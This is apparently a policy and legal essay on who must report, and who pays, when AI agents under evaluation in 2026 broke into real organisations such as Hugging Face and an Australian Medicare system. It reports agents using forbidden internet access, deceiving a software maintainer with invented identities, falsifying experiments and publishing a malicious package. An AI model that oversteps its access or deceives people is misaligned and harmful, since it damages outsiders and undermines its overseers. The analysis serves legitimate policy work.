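Three American states have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident": California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that all three laws define the term identically. The definition has four categories, none of which clearly covers a test in which an AI system breaks into a real company.

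| Category of critical safety incident | Does the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk materialises, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage | No, because the harm is far too small |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No, unless somebody is hurt |
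| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

Arnold and Llerena applied the fourth category to the Hugging Face intrusion a few days after OpenAI disclosed it. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may only have used every available means to finish the task. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the intrusion arguably fell outside the exception for tests. A materially increased risk of catastrophe seemed hardest to show, because the financial losses were limited and nobody was injured. METR and Redwood later found falsified experiments in some transcripts, but these strengthen the case for deception only a little, because faking an experiment is not obviously an attempt to defeat monitoring.

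The other accidents fit the law even less well. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 invented identities to deceive a software maintainer, but the law covers only deception "against the frontier developer". A model could therefore deceive any number of outsiders without creating a reportable incident. Nobody has suggested that Opus 4.7 hid its break-in from Anthropic. The exception for tests of deception wouldn't apply to the Medicare agent, which was not in such a test, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI either.

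Even when an incident must be reported, the report may contain little information. The developer has to give the date and a short description to state officials, not to the victim. In California, developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in a dangerous field or expose a security failure, even if nobody has been hurt. At present, a developer may need to know whether a model was deceptive before it knows whether to report, although reports are largely meant to help find that out. Arnold and Llerena also suggest that companies send a simple notice first and a fuller report later, and that officials have powers to investigate.

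A wider duty would produce more reports, and officials might struggle to spot the important ones. OpenAI's 100 or more notices give a rough idea of the volume. A state agency could read that many short notices but could not investigate them all. A separate duty to warn the victim would be more useful to the shop, and would take the developer little effort once it had identified the shop.

### Who reports when an evaluator runs the test

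The state laws put the duty to report on the frontier developer, which in California means a company that has trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Evaluators that only test models and hosts that only rent out machines have no such duty. If Irregular's environment had produced a reportable incident, Anthropic would have had to report it, even though Irregular held the network logs.

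Suppose an evaluator discovers a reportable break-in on 1 March and tells the developer on 31 March. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a report on 15 April would be on time, 45 days after the evaluator knew. Only a deadline in the testing contract can shorten the first 30 days, and the shop has no right to enforce it.

Another reporting gap arises when developers share an evaluator. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each knew mainly about their own models' behaviour in Irregular's environment. Three separate reports might not have shown that the incidents had a common cause, but Irregular could have explained that cause in a single report. Reporting laws would work better if the organisation running the test also had to send a first notice and the developer added what it knows about the model.

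### Reporting duties in Europe and Australia

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A break-in that exposed thousands of people's personal data might count as a breach of those laws, but the deletion of one account probably wouldn't.

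Developers that signed the EU's code of practice have agreed to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure within two days. Meta did not sign the code, but the EU AI Act's own reporting duty can still apply to it.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act largely excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, so it is unclear how it applies to an unreleased model. These duties again fall on the model's provider, not on an outside evaluator.

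Australia is planning stricter rules after the Medicare case. PM&C recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents with fixed deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome a mandatory regime. In November the government announced a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. Parliament will have to define "rapidly" as a number of days, and decide whether the deadline should run from when a developer finds a breach or from when it should have found it.

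### Hacking laws and the missing intention

Hacking someone's computer is a crime in most countries, but lawmakers wrote the offences with human hackers in mind. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The staff at OpenAI and Irregular intended the models to attack simulated targets, and nobody has shown that they wanted the models to breach a real company's systems.

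In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) of the law firm Ballard Spahr suggest a way round this, using the part of the Act that covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company could be reckless if it switched off a model's safeguards and ran the model on a machine with some connection to the outside world.

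That describes recklessness well, but in this offence recklessness applies only to the damage, and the access must be intentional. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court either that the agent's access counts as the company's or that running such an agent near an open connection amounts to intending what it does. No court has decided either question.

The two cases that Cohen and colleagues offer as guidance don't quite match the tests of 2026, in which the companies apparently intended neither the access nor the damage. In both cases, the defendant had intended the access but not the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had written a self-replicating program to spread to other people's computers, where it damaged university, government and military machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a claim proceed over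 a remote update that Porsche had meant to send to a car and that had unintentionally damaged the car's systems.

An executive order of June 2026 directs the US Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order may make an investigation more likely, but it doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove.

British law has a similar limit, because the main offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to secure unauthorised access. In *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya says it thinks OpenAI lacked that intention, and identifies a possible gap in the law where a company negligently or recklessly releases a system that causes harm. Another offence in the Act does cover recklessness about impairing a computer, but the person must know that the act is unauthorised, and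 an engineer who believes the network is closed doesn't know this.

Australia's review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a model that causes harm and did not take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. This would remove the problem of intention. As described, the offence applies only to the model's developer, so it would not cover an evaluator that left its own network open. It could still be useful in external tests if the developer's "reasonable steps" included demanding proof that the evaluator's network was closed.

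### One claim against three companies

A breached company can seek compensation without a criminal conviction. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims, but the company would have to prove a violation, including intentional access, and it can't sue under the Act for negligent software design. An ordinary negligence claim is therefore more promising. It requires a duty to take care, a failure to do so, and harm that the failure caused.

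Suppose a model in an external test breaks into the database of a small retailer in California. The retailer loses $800,000: $400,000 for investigators and repairs, $150,000 for notifying its customers, and $250,000 in lost sales. The evaluator had built the test network and left it open to the internet. The developer had switched off the cyber classifiers and told the model in a prompt that it had no internet access, without asking for proof. The host had rented out the machines and left the firewall as the evaluator had set it.

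| Defendant | The retailer's best argument | The defendant's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | It controlled the network and could have tested the connection in minutes | It owed no duty to protect a stranger from a purely financial loss |
| Developer | It supplied an unfiltered model without checking that the network was closed | It had hired a specialist to run the test |
| Host | It ran the machines from which the attack came | It followed its customer's settings and knew nothing about the test |

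The claim against the host is much the weakest, unless someone had warned the host about the attack and it did nothing.

The evaluator's reply has some support in California law. Courts there generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, with no injury or property damage, unless the two sides have a special relationship. The retailer could argue that altered or deleted data is damaged property, but that argument would be harder to make if the model had only copied the data.

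Proving carelessness may be easier. The retailer can't see inside the model, but Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts don't always need to. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. A court might similarly infer fault when a model attacks a real website from a network that was supposed to be closed. The inference would be weaker if the model had escaped through a software flaw that nobody knew about.

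Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Anthropic, for example, could not have avoided a claim by saying that Mythos 5 decided on its own to publish a malicious package. A defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault.

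Mishcon de Reya expects the next company in OpenAI's position to find it harder to argue that it couldn't have known. That argument may already have been difficult for OpenAI to make about the Medicare breach in June. The public had not yet heard of any such incident, but one of OpenAI's own teams had seen agents with forbidden internet access in late May.

### Contractors, and a defendant that can't pay

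The developer will also say that the network was its contractor's responsibility. A company is not usually liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but exceptions include choosing the contractor carelessly, keeping control of the part of the work that went wrong, and commissioning especially dangerous work. The retailer could argue that testing an unfiltered hacking model is especially dangerous, and that the developer kept some control by writing the prompt and holding the key to the model.

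These exceptions could discourage developers from supervising their evaluators, because a developer that inspects the network looks more like a party in control of it. But a developer that doesn't inspect it is also at risk, because the retailer can claim that the developer was itself careless in supplying the model without asking for proof, whoever was responsible for the network. Some evaluators aren't contractors. AISI tests models as a government body, so a claim against a developer over an AISI test would have to rest on what the developer itself did.

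Suppose a jury finds the evaluator 70% at fault and the developer 30%, but the evaluator can pay only $200,000.

| Rule | Evaluator pays | Developer pays | Retailer still out of pocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its own share | $200,000 | $240,000 | $360,000 |
| Joint liability | $200,000 | $600,000 | $0 |

Under joint liability, the victim can collect all the damages from any liable defendant, which can then try to recover the others' shares. California applies this rule to financial losses, though not to losses such as distress, so the retailer would recover the full $800,000. The developer would pay 75% of the damages although it bore 30% of the fault. That seems harsh, but otherwise the shortfall would fall on the retailer, which was not at fault and had no say in the choice of evaluator. Joint liability also gives the developer a financial reason to ask whether its evaluator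 has insurance.

### The EU's new product rules

From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on product liability will cover software, including AI. A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and in some cases can presume a defect if the technology makes it too difficult to prove one.

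The directive won't help the retailer, because only individuals can claim. They can claim for death, injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for work. If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person might have a claim. The Australian gym member who lost a place to someone else's agent would not have one under such rules, because they don't cover the loss of a class.

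The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so an unreleased model in a test may not be covered. The directive therefore protects consumers better from AI products but does little for the outsiders harmed in 2026, most of which were organisations.

### Strict liability or fault

Under strict liability, the retailer would only have to prove that the defendant's test caused its loss, not that anyone had been careless. Courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to extend it to the makers of AI under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Legislators could still pass a law that makes AI developers strictly liable.

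One argument for strict liability is that the companies running the test hold nearly all the evidence about what precautions they took. Suppose a thorough connection test costs an evaluator $10,000 and would remove a 2% chance of an $800,000 loss. The test is worth doing because it would prevent an expected loss of $16,000.

| Rule | What the evaluator can expect to pay if it skips the test | Does it test? |
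|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, and every victim finds out | $16,000 | Yes |
| Fault, and victims can prove carelessness half the time | $8,000 | No |
| Strict liability, but only one victim in three finds out | $5,333 | No |

A fault standard fails in this example because victims can't always prove what happened. Defenders of the standard can reply that better access to evidence would solve that problem without making careful companies pay. For instance, a law could presume that an evaluator was careless unless it produced a record of a connection test done before the run. An honest evaluator could easily meet that requirement.

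The third row is a problem for both sides, since two of Anthropic's first three victims had not noticed the intrusions. Strict liability could make this worse, because a developer that searched its old transcripts would create claims against itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both searched theirs voluntarily. Legislators could reduce this danger by making the penalty for concealing an incident larger than the likely compensation, but that penalty wouldn't apply to a developer that never searched its transcripts.

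Fairness is another reason for strict liability. The developer gains from the test, and the public may gain from a safer model, while the retailer bears a risk it never accepted. If the test is worth running, its sponsors should be able to pay for the damage it causes. However, liability could drive small evaluators out of the field. Developers could then release models with less outside scrutiny, and more outsiders might be harmed. This is a serious objection to unlimited strict liability for evaluators, but a weaker objection to strict liability for large developers, which could pay through insurance.

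Courts are also poor at setting standards in a new field. Axios notes that norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, so a judge might excuse a missing monitor because other evaluators didn't have one either. AISI described its combination of open internet access and disabled filters as common practice. Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide whether common practice was good enough. Calo thinks that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Negligence law also gives companies a reason to keep good records. Cohen and colleagues advise them to document each decision to reduce a safeguard, including who approved it, because a record of careful analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness.

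Strict liability fits best when a network was supposed to be closed, because a court can treat the question of whether it was open as a simple one of fact. The operator could be strictly liable for the direct costs of any break-in through the network, up to a limit, and the developer would pay the rest. A fault standard suits harder questions, such as whether a company should have foreseen an unknown software flaw or judged a new model too persistent for an old test range. Lior likewise thinks leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, while hosts and deployers take a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

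### Investigations and lawsuits

Officials had taken only limited action over the accidents when Axios published its report in August. More than a dozen American state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face intrusion. Such a request often comes before an investigation but is not an accusation. The dozen lawsuits against OpenAI that the report mentions concern deaths, mental distress and other harm that ChatGPT allegedly contributed to, not break-ins by agents. No settlement with an organisation breached during a 2026 test appears to be public.

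In Australia, the government said it was considering whether the Medicare breach had broken the law, and several AI experts called for OpenAI's prosecution. On 10 November a reporter asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically committed an offence. Albanese did not answer directly.
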